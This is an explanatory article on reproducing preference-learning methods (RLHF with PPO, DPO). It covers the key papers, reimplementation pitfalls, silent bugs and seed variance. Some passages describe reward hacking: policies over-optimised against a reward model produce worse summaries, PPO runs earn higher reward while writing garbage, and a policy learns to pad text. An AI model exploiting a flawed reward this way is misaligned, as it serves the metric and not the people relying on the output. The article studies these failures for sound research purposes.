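# Reproducing and verifying reward-modelling and preference-learning methods

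## How preference learning works and what it means to reproduce a result

Preference learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it where people can recognise a good result, such as a good summary or a helpful reply, but cannot easily write a formula for one. An early large demonstration was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing a video game or moving a simulated robot. A neural network learned to predict which clip the person would choose, and its output served as the reward for training the agent. Teaching one simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Researchers later applied the same method to language models, usually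 calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A paper that proposes an improvement to this recipe reports a number produced by a long series of steps. Anyone who wants to check the number has to know those steps.

### From Reddit posts to a trained summariser

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. It began as a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of general text.

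The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. After filtering, there were 123,169 examples, each a post with its author's own summary, and about 5% were held back for validation.

Next they collected preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Hired labellers read a post and two candidate summaries, each written by the model or a human, and picked the better one. The released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The labels are noisy because labellers agreed with each other only 72% of the time in the training data, and most pairs went to a single labeller.

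The pairs then served to train a reward model, a network that gives any summary a single score. Stiennon and colleagues took the SFT model and added a final layer that outputs one number. To connect scores to choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that a person picks one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Writing r(x, y) for the score of summary y of post x, the loss for one pair is

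−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If both summaries get the same score, the gap is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693, the same as for guessing. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, σ(2) is about 0.881 and the loss falls to about 0.127. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.127. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

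Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, because only the gap between two scores enters the formula. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same summary quite different scores, so somebody checking a rebuilt reward model should compare how well it orders pairs, not its raw scores. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

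Last comes the policy, the model that will actually write the summaries. It begins as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher-scoring text. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to summary y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The subtracted term is therefore called the KL penalty. The coefficient β scales the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0.05. If the policy makes each token of a 40-token summary about 1.65 times as likely as the SFT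 model did, the logarithm is about 20 and the penalty is about 1 point. Under Bradley-Terry, people choose a summary that scores 1 point higher than its rival 73% of the time.

The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with an earlier version of their reward model by training policies with different values of β. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. So the same code with a different β can produce a better or worse model than the one in the paper.

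"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports as its main result that labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%.

### Training without a separate reward model

PPO is expensive, since it keeps three or four networks in memory and generates fresh text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the penalised objective. For any reward r, the best possible policy has the form

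π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model (normally the SFT model) and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output, which is impractical. But the equation can run the other way and give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

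Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

The score of an output now measures how much more likely the output is under the policy than under the reference model. The policy also serves as the reward model, so fitting it to the preference pairs trains both at once. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.693, as before.

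The algebra describes an exact optimum, which real training does not reach. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps scoring new samples from the changing policy. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DPO does as well as PPO. The same is true of the many later variants of its loss, known together as direct alignment methods.

### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

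A *rerun* repeats an experiment with the original code and data. A *reimplementation* is new code written from the method's published description. A *replication* tests the same claim with new code, data or models.

Researchers do not agree on what "reproduced" and "replicated" mean. ACM, the computing society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, and in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) it swapped its definitions of the two words. ACM now uses "reproduced" for a result that another team obtains with the original authors' materials and "replicated" for one obtained with independently developed materials. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "replicability" for studies that each gather their own data. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions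 from six contexts and found them incompatible. When researchers report that they "reproduced" a result, readers therefore have to check what the work involved.

A successful **rerun** shows that the released code and data yield the published numbers, which rules out a mistyped table or an invented result. It does not show that the code does what the paper describes, or that the experiment was sound. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), a paper on verifiability in machine learning, lists faults that readers cannot see in a paper's text, such as code that trains on the test data. Rerunning that code would produce the same inflated score. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes results that are reproducible in the strict sense but meaningless because the set-up was wrong.

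A failed rerun has several possible causes. The National Academies expect near-bitwise agreement in many computational fields, but training a neural network involves random choices and rounding differences between machines, so a small discrepancy is weak evidence of a problem. A large one points to missing or altered files or, as Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest, to authors who published the best of several attempts. Preference learning also has practical limits. Reinforcement learning on the larger OpenAI summariser took about 320 GPU-days, and rerunning the code does not repeat the labellers' judgements of the summaries.

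A successful reimplementation is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of the original code, because it shows that the published description is sufficient and that the result does not depend on a quirk of that code. If the new team used the same data or evaluation method, the result could still depend on flaws in them.

A failed reproduction is hard to interpret because the paper may omit a step, the new code may contain a mistake, or the original result may have come from a mistake that the new code lacks. The best-known figures come from Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their code. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, he succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant that at least 75% of a paper's claims held up. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. This suggests that many failures come from missing information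 rather than false results, though authors who trust their work may also be more willing to answer questions.

For a reimplementation to be exact, all of the following have to match:

- the code, including processing steps that the paper leaves out;
- the hyperparameters, meaning settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and β;
- the data, with the same filtering and the same preference labels;
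- the starting model, down to its pretrained weights;
- the seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the data;
- the judge, whether that is a group of people or a language model with a particular prompt.

A replication deliberately changes parts of the original setup. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summariser using Pythia, an openly available family of models. They used one learning rate for every stage, where the original team had searched for a good value at each, and ran four seeds per model size. They trained their reward models on the original comparisons by OpenAI's labellers, but for the final evaluation they used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, instead of people to choose between summaries. As in the original study, larger models produced summaries that beat the human-written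 ones more often, which is the pattern Huang and colleagues had set out to reproduce.

This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on OpenAI's original models or on having people as the final judges. The preference labels were the same, so it does not show whether other labellers' choices would have led to the same pattern. It is not evidence for or against the 61% figure, since both the models and the judge were different. It also does not show that the 2020 paper alone is enough to rebuild the system, because Huang and colleagues also had OpenAI's released code and used it to correct a formula misprinted in the paper.

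When a replication fails, the original claim may be false, or it may be true only under narrower conditions than first thought. The National Academies stress that a failed replication does not by itself mean that anyone made an error, and that it takes further work to find out which explanation is correct.

### What a paper is claiming

The value of a successful check depends on which claim it tests. A paper may claim that its method works, that it beats a baseline (the existing method it is compared with), or that it works better for the reason the paper gives. Papers often make all three claims at once, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the others.

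To verify that a method works, a checker has to train a policy and show that it outperforms the model it started from on held-out prompts, across several seeds. The checker should not measure this with the reward model, because the policy was optimised to score well on it. Some influential early evidence was limited by this standard. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs for most of their curves, but each curve with real human feedback came from a single run.

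When a paper compares a new method with a baseline, both should have the same starting model, data and judge, and a comparable amount of tuning. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, as judged by GPT-4. In a direct comparison with PPO, human raters chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when prompted to consider conciseness and 47% when not, so changing the prompt reversed the winner. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues could not find settings at which an available PPO model beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with no preference training, and they used another method as a rough stand-in for PPO. A rerun would reproduce all these numbers without showing whether the comparison was fair to PPO. Testing that requires a new comparison in which both methods are tuned. Gorbatovski,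 Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did this for a group of direct alignment methods and found that the advantages reported earlier often disappeared.

The stated reason for an improvement is the hardest part to verify. The checker has to change only the component that supposedly caused the improvement, hold everything else fixed, and rule out other explanations. In metric learning, a related field that trains networks to measure similarity, Raff and colleagues describe papers that introduced a new loss together with new network layers and a new optimiser, but credited the whole gain to the loss.

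Stiennon and colleagues faced a rival explanation of this sort because their policies wrote longer summaries than the baselines did. They estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between human feedback and supervised training in the larger model. Even after a correction for length, labellers preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The researchers could not test a second rival explanation, that some of the gain came from extra human work rather than from learning from comparisons. The labellers had put in thousands of hours, but the supervised baseline got no equivalent amount of new, high-quality example summaries because collecting them would have cost too much.

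Christiano and colleagues had a similarly puzzling result on simulated robots, where their method, given 1,400 artificial labels generated from the true reward, did slightly better than training on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward might give more useful guidance along the way, but said the cause could also be the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration. Repeating the experiment could confirm the result but would not show which explanation is correct.

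## Rebuilding a system from its published description

Christiano and colleagues describe their 2017 method in about two pages, a normal length for a conference paper, and give further settings in an appendix. Matthew Rahtz tried to rebuild the system from that description as a side project. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) reports his hours, his costs and the mistakes that delayed him.

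### Rahtz's rebuild of the 2017 system

The system has three parts that run at the same time. One plays the game and trains the agent, one shows a person pairs of clips and collects the answers, and one trains the reward model on those answers. The agent needs the latest reward model, the reward model needs new answers, and the person needs clips of what the agent is doing now. Christiano and colleagues say in one sentence that the parts run asynchronously and what data passes between them, but they leave the reader to work out how to build the connections.

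Rahtz explains his solution in the notes to his released code, *learning from human preferences*. Clips are easy to produce and the agent should never have to wait, so the game-playing process adds a clip to the queue only when the queue is empty and discards the rest. The process that collects human answers does wait until each one has been passed on, because answers take more effort to get. Two processes need the reward model, one to train it and one to score the agent's play, so each keeps a copy and the software sends every update from one to the other. Faults in this kind of code are easy to miss. Rahtz had a bug in his multithreading for several months, and its only sign was a small, unexplained drop in the number of game frames processed per second.

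He had planned for about three months, which he considered a pessimistic estimate, and the work took about eight. Events outside the project caused some of the delay, but so did debugging. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple test task took him four times as long as writing the first implementation. He spent about $850 on cloud computing, which paid for 442 hours of GPU time and 7,700 CPU core-hours, and used another 1,500 hours on his university's machines.

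Near the end, Rahtz discovered that he needed several random seeds for every test, which added a lot to the bill. He could no longer train an agent on his easiest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, so he ran three copies of a job that had worked before, and only one succeeded. With several seeds per test, three runs of the game Pong used 480 processor-hours.

The worst bug was in normalisation, which means rescaling numbers to a standard range. Rahtz had rescaled the game images for the agent but forgotten to do so for the reward model, and he had also made a mistake in rescaling the rewards. Training runs failed for a couple of months before he found the cause. The reward model's accuracy was fine throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. Accuracy depends only on which of two clips gets the higher score, but the agent learns from the scores themselves, so a reward model can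 order clips correctly and still give the agent a badly scaled signal. Rahtz got his clue when he tried feeding in the difference between successive frames and saw a large improvement. He realised that the subtraction had removed the constant background of the image.

The paper does mention normalisation, at least for the rewards. Christiano and colleagues write that they normalised them to zero mean and constant standard deviation, which they call a typical preprocessing step. A rebuilder also needs a correct way to compute a running mean and variance while the reward model keeps changing, and Rahtz found that tricky.

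A second bug involved dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. The reward model uses the same network to score both clips in a pair, so the same parts should be off for both. During a final tidy-up, Rahtz noticed that his code made a separate random choice for each clip. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same. He does not explain why. His working system depended on what he regarded as a mistake, so someone who implemented dropout correctly from the paper might have ended up with a system that failed.

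Rahtz did not need every feature that the paper describes. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Rahtz used one model and picked clips at random. He also left out an adaptive form of regularisation and asked for preferences at a constant rate, where the original system gradually asked for fewer. His agents still learned to move the dot and play Pong from artificial preferences, and to drive alongside other cars in the racing game Enduro from human ones. These tasks are a small part of the original set and include none of the simulated robots, so the omitted features may matter elsewhere.

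Rahtz left out the paper's assumption of a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because he found no way to include it that would affect the gradients. It can be included by replacing P, the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice, with 0.9P + 0.05 in the loss. If P is 0.01, the ordinary loss, −log P, is about 4.6, and its slope with respect to the gap between the two clips' scores has a size of 0.99. The replacement reduces the loss to about 2.8 and the size of the slope to about 0.15, so a careless click in this case has only about 15% as much effect on the gradient. The paper's sentence contains enough information to derive this change to the loss, but a competent programmer read it and did not see how.

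### Matching the curves of OpenAI's 2019 code

Rahtz could check his system only by watching whether the agent learned. A team with the original code can run a stricter test. In 2019 OpenAI released code for training the language model GPT-2 on human preferences, for example to continue a text in a positive or vividly descriptive style. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a 2023 Hugging Face blog post by Huang and colleagues, describes a rewrite of that code. They counted the rewrite as a success when its learning curves, which plot measures such as reward during training, nearly matched those from OpenAI's code.

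This is more demanding than comparing final scores, because two programs with different faults can finish at the same score but are less likely to match throughout training. It also requires a working copy of the original, which was hard to get after four years. Part of OpenAI's dataset was lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar data. The code needed an old version of the TensorFlow library that would not run on newer A100 GPUs, and it needed more memory than the smaller version of the older V100 had. The only suitable type of machine had eight 32-gigabyte V100s, and only Amazon rented it, for about $31 an hour.

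The team then had to match many small details. Each token in a language model's input has a position number. When a text is shorter than others in its batch, the code fills the gap with padding tokens, which must not advance the count. To reproduce OpenAI's output with Hugging Face's library, Huang and colleagues had to put the padding on the left and supply corrected position numbers when computing probabilities. They had to leave those numbers out when generating text, because the library already makes the correction at that point and supplying them made generation collapse.

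OpenAI's code also divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature, both when the model generates text and when it later computes that text's probability. The temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. In an informal test without the second division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The libraries also compute variance differently. TensorFlow's function divides by the number of values, while PyTorch's default divides by one less. For nine rewards running from 1.2 to 2.0, TensorFlow gives 0.0667 and PyTorch gives 0.0750. For 512 values the gap would be only 0.2%.

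The most surprising difference was in Adam, the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them upwards early in training. It then moves the weight by roughly the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. PyTorch adds ε after correcting v, and TensorFlow adds it before. Written in the same form, the two versions add different amounts to the uncorrected √v at step t:

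PyTorch: ε√(1 − β₂^t)  TensorFlow: ε

Here β₂ controls how slowly the influence of old gradients on v decays. With β₂ at its usual value of 0.999 and ε at 0.00001, PyTorch adds about 0.0000003 to the denominator at the first step, 32 times less than TensorFlow. A smaller denominator means a larger step, so PyTorch changes the policy more in early training. Two teams using different libraries could therefore get different updates even if a paper accurately reports "Adam, ε = 0.00001" and both follow it.

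To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on them with each version of Adam. The measurements below use PPO's probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO clips this ratio, here to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep any single update from changing the policy too much.

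| After two passes over the recorded data | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch code rewritten to follow TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

This is very clean evidence on an implementation detail, since only the optimizer differed. The effect on a finished model is less clear. The two versions performed about equally well with the smallest GPT-2, but with the largest, GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced sharp rises in KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run with a target of 6.

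Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the 2019 summarisation results. One run of OpenAI's code took almost four days, which costs just under $3,000 at Amazon's price, and training was brittle. The reward went up, but the model did not learn to copy well-chosen sentences from the source, the behaviour OpenAI had reported. The blog post is therefore good evidence that the new code matches the old code on the style tasks. We cannot tell from it whether the 2019 paper's text would have been enough to rebuild the system, because the team read the code line by line.

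### The summariser in 25 details

In 2024, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the summariser by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, ran every stage with four seeds at each size, and wrote down 25 numbered details. Some of these details only record the set-up, such as the type of GPU, while others are choices that a reasonable programmer could have made differently.

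The first such choice is how to shorten long posts. The prompt is limited to 512 tokens and consists of the forum's name, the title, the post and the closing cue "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for a summary). If the prompt is too long, OpenAI's code removes the last paragraph of the post, which in one example shortens the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Cutting the prompt at token 512 would keep more of the post, but the text would break off abruptly and lose the cue, so nothing would indicate that a summary should come next. The placement of spaces also matters, because the software that splits text into tokens treats a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. The prompt ends without a space, and the summary begins with one.

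Summaries in a batch have different lengths, so the code pads the short ones, and the loss should ignore the padding. GPT-2 and similar models have no padding token, so programmers commonly reuse the token that marks the end of a summary. Suppose the summary is "Lost my keys" and, for simplicity, each word is one token.

| Token | In the loss if the end and padding tokens differ | In the loss if they are the same |
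|---|---|---|
| Lost | yes | yes |
| my | yes | yes |
| keys | yes | yes |
| end of summary | yes | no |
| padding | no | no |

In the last column, the code cannot distinguish the real end token from the padding, so it masks both. The model is trained to write "keys" after "my" but never to stop after "keys". According to Huang and colleagues, a model trained this way often keeps writing. The loss looks normal because every token it includes is correct.

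Dropout comes up again here, for a different reason from Rahtz's. Before PPO makes its first update on a batch, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the text, so every probability ratio should be exactly 1. Dropout changes these ratios because it switches off different parts of the network on each pass. If a token had a probability of 0.30 when it was generated and 0.38 on the next pass, its ratio is 1.27. If that token belongs to a summary that did better than expected, PPO's limit on policy change excludes it from the update, although the policy has not changed. Dropout adds the same noise to the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off, as OpenAI had, and did so in all three stages of training for consistency.

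The reward model has an extra final layer, called the reward head, that multiplies each of the d numbers in the network's internal summary of the text by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start as random values around zero. Stiennon and colleagues' paper gives the spread of these values as 1/(d + 1), but their code uses 1/√(d + 1), and Huang and colleagues call the printed version a typo. If both are standard deviations and d = 2048, the printed value is about 0.0005 and the value in the code is about 0.022, roughly 45 times as large. If the d numbers have a typical size of 1, the first scores from an untrained head will vary by about 0.02 with the printed value and by about 1 with the value in the code.

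However, statisticians usually write the variance, the square of the standard deviation, in the place where this formula appears. If the printed 1/(d + 1) is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.022, which agrees with the code. So the paper may contain an unexplained convention instead of an error, but a reader who has only the paper cannot tell which.

Huang and colleagues did not train a reward model with the wrong value, so they did not test whether it would matter. A rough calculation suggests that training would not erase the difference. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for about 1,450 steps, and Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight could move about 0.004 at most. A head that started at 0.0005 would still end up much smaller than one that started at 0.022, and the rest of the network would have to compensate, which it might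 do easily.

The score is the number the head produces at the end token. The head also produces a number at every other token, but training doesn't use those, so they mean nothing. In one example from a 1-billion-parameter model, the number is −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 a few tokens later, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end token. The code finds the score by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the end and padding tokens were the same, the search would stop at the end token, and stepping back would return the question mark's 0.24 instead.

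Reading the released code does not settle every question of this kind. In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues described OpenAI's summarisation code as taking the score at the position just before the end token, but the 2024 paper gives the position as the end token itself.

A summary without an end token has no valid score. The model released by Stiennon and colleagues always finishes within 48 tokens. From this and the older 2019 code, Huang and colleagues inferred a procedure they call the EOS (end of sequence) trick. The policy always generates a fixed number of tokens, which is 53 in the rebuilt version because its tokenizer splits text slightly differently. The code then discards everything after the first end token, or sets the score to −1 if there is none. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the −1 score, and they give no results without it.

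The fixed score also makes the reward model's zero point matter, although the zero point doesn't affect the predicted preferences. Adding 100 points to every score would make −1 a catastrophic penalty, while subtracting 100 would make never stopping the policy's best option. Like the original, the rebuilt system sets the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. Even then, −1 is a penalty only relative to summaries that score higher. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to one sample from the smallest SFT model, so a weak policy early in training could have earned a higher reward by failing to finish, though the trained models did eventually learn to stop.

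The last two details rescale numbers during PPO. Reward whitening divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation but keeps their average the same. Huang and colleagues tested PPO with and without it. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and beat the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower win rate seems to come from the shorter length.

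Advantage whitening works on a different quantity. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the text, and the advantage is how far the actual reward exceeds that prediction. Whitening subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Three summaries that beat the prediction by 3, 4 and 5 points end up with advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so PPO makes the first one less likely even though it did better than expected. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF that, without whitening, a batch in which all the rewards are high or all are low could produce an outsized update. Huang and colleagues whitened the advantages in their runs but did not report runs without whitening.

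### What the rebuilt summariser matched

Larger models did better at every stage, which was the pattern Huang and colleagues were looking for. The SFT models' summaries overlapped more with the human-written ones as size increased. The reward models matched the labellers' choices on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of held-out pairs, from the smallest size to the largest, and the four seeds at each size differed by less than a percentage point. After PPO, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO summaries were longer than SFT summaries, but they won more often at every length.

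Two of the runs at the smallest model size, 1 billion parameters, went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at a penalty of 0.05 per unit subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards. Both policies still achieved a higher total reward, the quantity PPO maximises, than the runs of the same size that behaved normally. However, GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policies were producing long strings of words without spaces between them.

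These runs used the same code, data and settings as comparable runs and differed only in the seed, so a team that ran one seed could have seen either outcome. Using a single learning rate for all stages may have contributed, but nobody tested that. The 1-billion-parameter reward models were also a weak guide, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the larger sizes reached 73% and 77%.

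Even the original code and data left some details of the system unclear. OpenAI had divided its comparisons into numbered batches with little documentation, and the smallest reward model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch to 77% on another. Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy on a million summaries, but the training set has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that OpenAI had shuffled the posts and gone through them about eight and a half times.

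Huang and colleagues also used the rebuilt pipeline to test DPO, which was introduced after the 2020 paper. They trained DPO on the same comparisons in the same order and used the scores implied by its policy to predict the labellers' choices. It was less accurate than the separate reward model at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suggest several possible reasons, including that DPO's loss applies to every token, while the reward model's applies only to the last.

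### Which details make a difference

All three rebuilds produced lists of things to get right. The evidence behind the items varies a great deal.

| Effect | Details | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops training or ruins the output | Normalising game images and rewards | Rahtz's runs failed until he fixed it |
| | Supplying position numbers during generation | Generation collapsed in Huang and colleagues' 2023 rewrite |
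| | Separate end and padding tokens | Huang and colleagues report models that do not stop, without figures |
| Changes the score or the size of updates | Reward whitening | Tested with and without; shorter summaries and fewer wins |
| | Where Adam adds its constant | Tested on identical data; about six times the KL divergence |
| | Dividing by the temperature | Informal test; faster-rising KL and worse performance |
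| Not isolated | Truncating by paragraph; dropout during PPO; the initial spread of the reward head; where to read the score; the score of −1; advantage whitening | A clear reason for most of them, but no comparison runs |

The last row holds most of the details that Huang and colleagues explained at length in 2024. Some hardly need testing. For example, reading a number that training never touched is wrong whatever the benchmark result. For others, the argument is good but the size of the effect is unknown. Rahtz's experience is a reason for caution, since he succeeded without features that the paper recommends and failed after correcting what looked like an obvious error.

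The compute required explains much of the gap. Removing ten details one at a time, at three model sizes with four seeds each, would take 120 PPO runs. The published lists are therefore best read as descriptions of a system that worked. Someone who copies every detail has a good chance of success, but the lists don't show how leaving one out would affect the result.

All of these findings come from models that are small and old by 2026 standards, trained mostly with PPO, which many developers have since replaced with simpler methods. A 45-fold difference in the starting weights of a reward head won't necessarily matter in the same way for a current model. The kinds of error remain more relevant than the specific numbers.

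### Errors that leave the training curves looking normal

Lambert tells his students that the hardest bugs are silent implementation mistakes, more than errors in the mathematics. Several items on his list match the details above almost exactly. One is placing the reward at the last position in the row instead of at the last token the model wrote, which in a padded batch puts it on padding. Another is computing the loss on padding tokens or on prompt tokens, which the policy did not write. A third is using stored probabilities where the code should compute fresh ones. PPO's ratio then stays close to 1, so training continues without the safeguard of clipping.

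A recent case involved TRL, a Hugging Face library that many developers use for this kind of training. It includes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a simpler relative of PPO that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an error in one line of the GRPO code. When correcting the KL penalty, the line weighted every token by the average probability ratio for the whole answer, instead of weighting each token by its own ratio. In a two-token answer where one token has become half as likely and the other 1.5 times as likely, the correct weights are 0.5 and 1.5, but the faulty line gave both tokens a weight of 1.

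The training loss fell as expected, but the gradients were wrong throughout every affected run. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A rerun with the same version of the library would have repeated the error and matched the original result. This is the reverse of the reward-head case, where people used the code to correct the paper. It is hard to say how much harm the error did, since a model can still train well with slightly wrong gradients.

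Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell, and devotes a chapter to a masking bug that "silently kills" supervised fine-tuning. Verma's rewards come from programs that check answers, not from a model of human preferences, so the book is only indirect evidence for preference learning. However, both approaches include a supervised stage that depends on masking the right tokens. None of these sources estimates how common silent errors are. Practitioners write about the errors they found, so published results may still be affected by errors that nobody noticed.

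Some checks take little effort. A programmer can print one training example and count which tokens enter the loss, which would expose a missing end token before any training. PPO's ratios should all be 1 before the first update, and some should move away from 1 afterwards. Lambert also recommends watching the share of clipped tokens. If it stays at zero, clipping has no effect, and if it exceeds 50%, the policy is changing too fast. The most thorough check, which Huang and colleagues used on Adam, is to feed both programs the same recorded data and compare their internal values after a few updates. This requires either a working copy of the original program or a record of its intermediate values, and papers seldom come with either.

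## Random variation between reward models and between training runs

Two programs can pass that kind of check and still produce different models, because training depends on random numbers. When Huang and colleagues trained their smallest summariser with PPO, two runs collapsed and others with the same code and data did not. If a rebuilt system scores two points below the published figure, the rebuilders need to know how much the original's score would have changed if its developers had retrained it without changes.

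### What a seed controls

A seed is the starting point for a program's random number generator. In preference learning, the generator's numbers set the initial weights of the reward head, the order of the training examples and the parts of the network that dropout switches off. During PPO, they also determine each token of each sampled response. A different word early in a summary changes the rest of the summary and its score, which changes the policy update and therefore every later summary. Evaluation adds randomness if the policy or the judge model samples its output.

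Using the same seed twice does not guarantee the same result, because the seed does not control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a different total. In a common 16-bit format, for example, the values just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the type of GPU, the batch size, the library version and, for some operations, which thread finishes first.

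The differences start small, but sampling can enlarge them. Suppose a program writes "cat" if its random number is below the probability of "cat", and "dog" otherwise. If the number is 0.30004 and rounding moves the probability from 0.3000 to 0.3001, the same seed produces "cat" instead of "dog". Stiennon and colleagues' policy generated about a million summaries during training, so a few such changes could easily occur.

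Runs with the same seed also stop being comparable when the program changes. If a new method adds a randomly initialised layer, that layer draws extra numbers from the random number generator, which changes the later random choices, possibly including the data order. Two methods that both ran with "seed 42" may have no random choices in common. Fixing the seed is still useful for finding bugs, but only repeated training with different seeds shows how much a result varies.

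### Reward functions that fit the data equally well

Random differences matter most where the training data do not determine the answer. Researchers call a training process underspecified when it reliably produces models that perform equally well on data similar to the training data but behave differently on dissimilar data.

Suppose that in every preference pair, the preferred summary gives three facts in 30 words and the rejected one gives two facts in 20 words. One reward model awards a point per fact, and another awards a point per ten words. Both score the preferred summary 1 point higher, so both have a loss of 0.313 on every pair, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish between them. But the first model would give a summary with two facts in 60 words a score of 2, and the second would give it 6, so a policy trained with the second model will learn to pad its summaries.

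Some of this freedom is harmless, such as a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. It causes problems for outputs unlike those in the training pairs, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such outputs because it keeps changing the policy.

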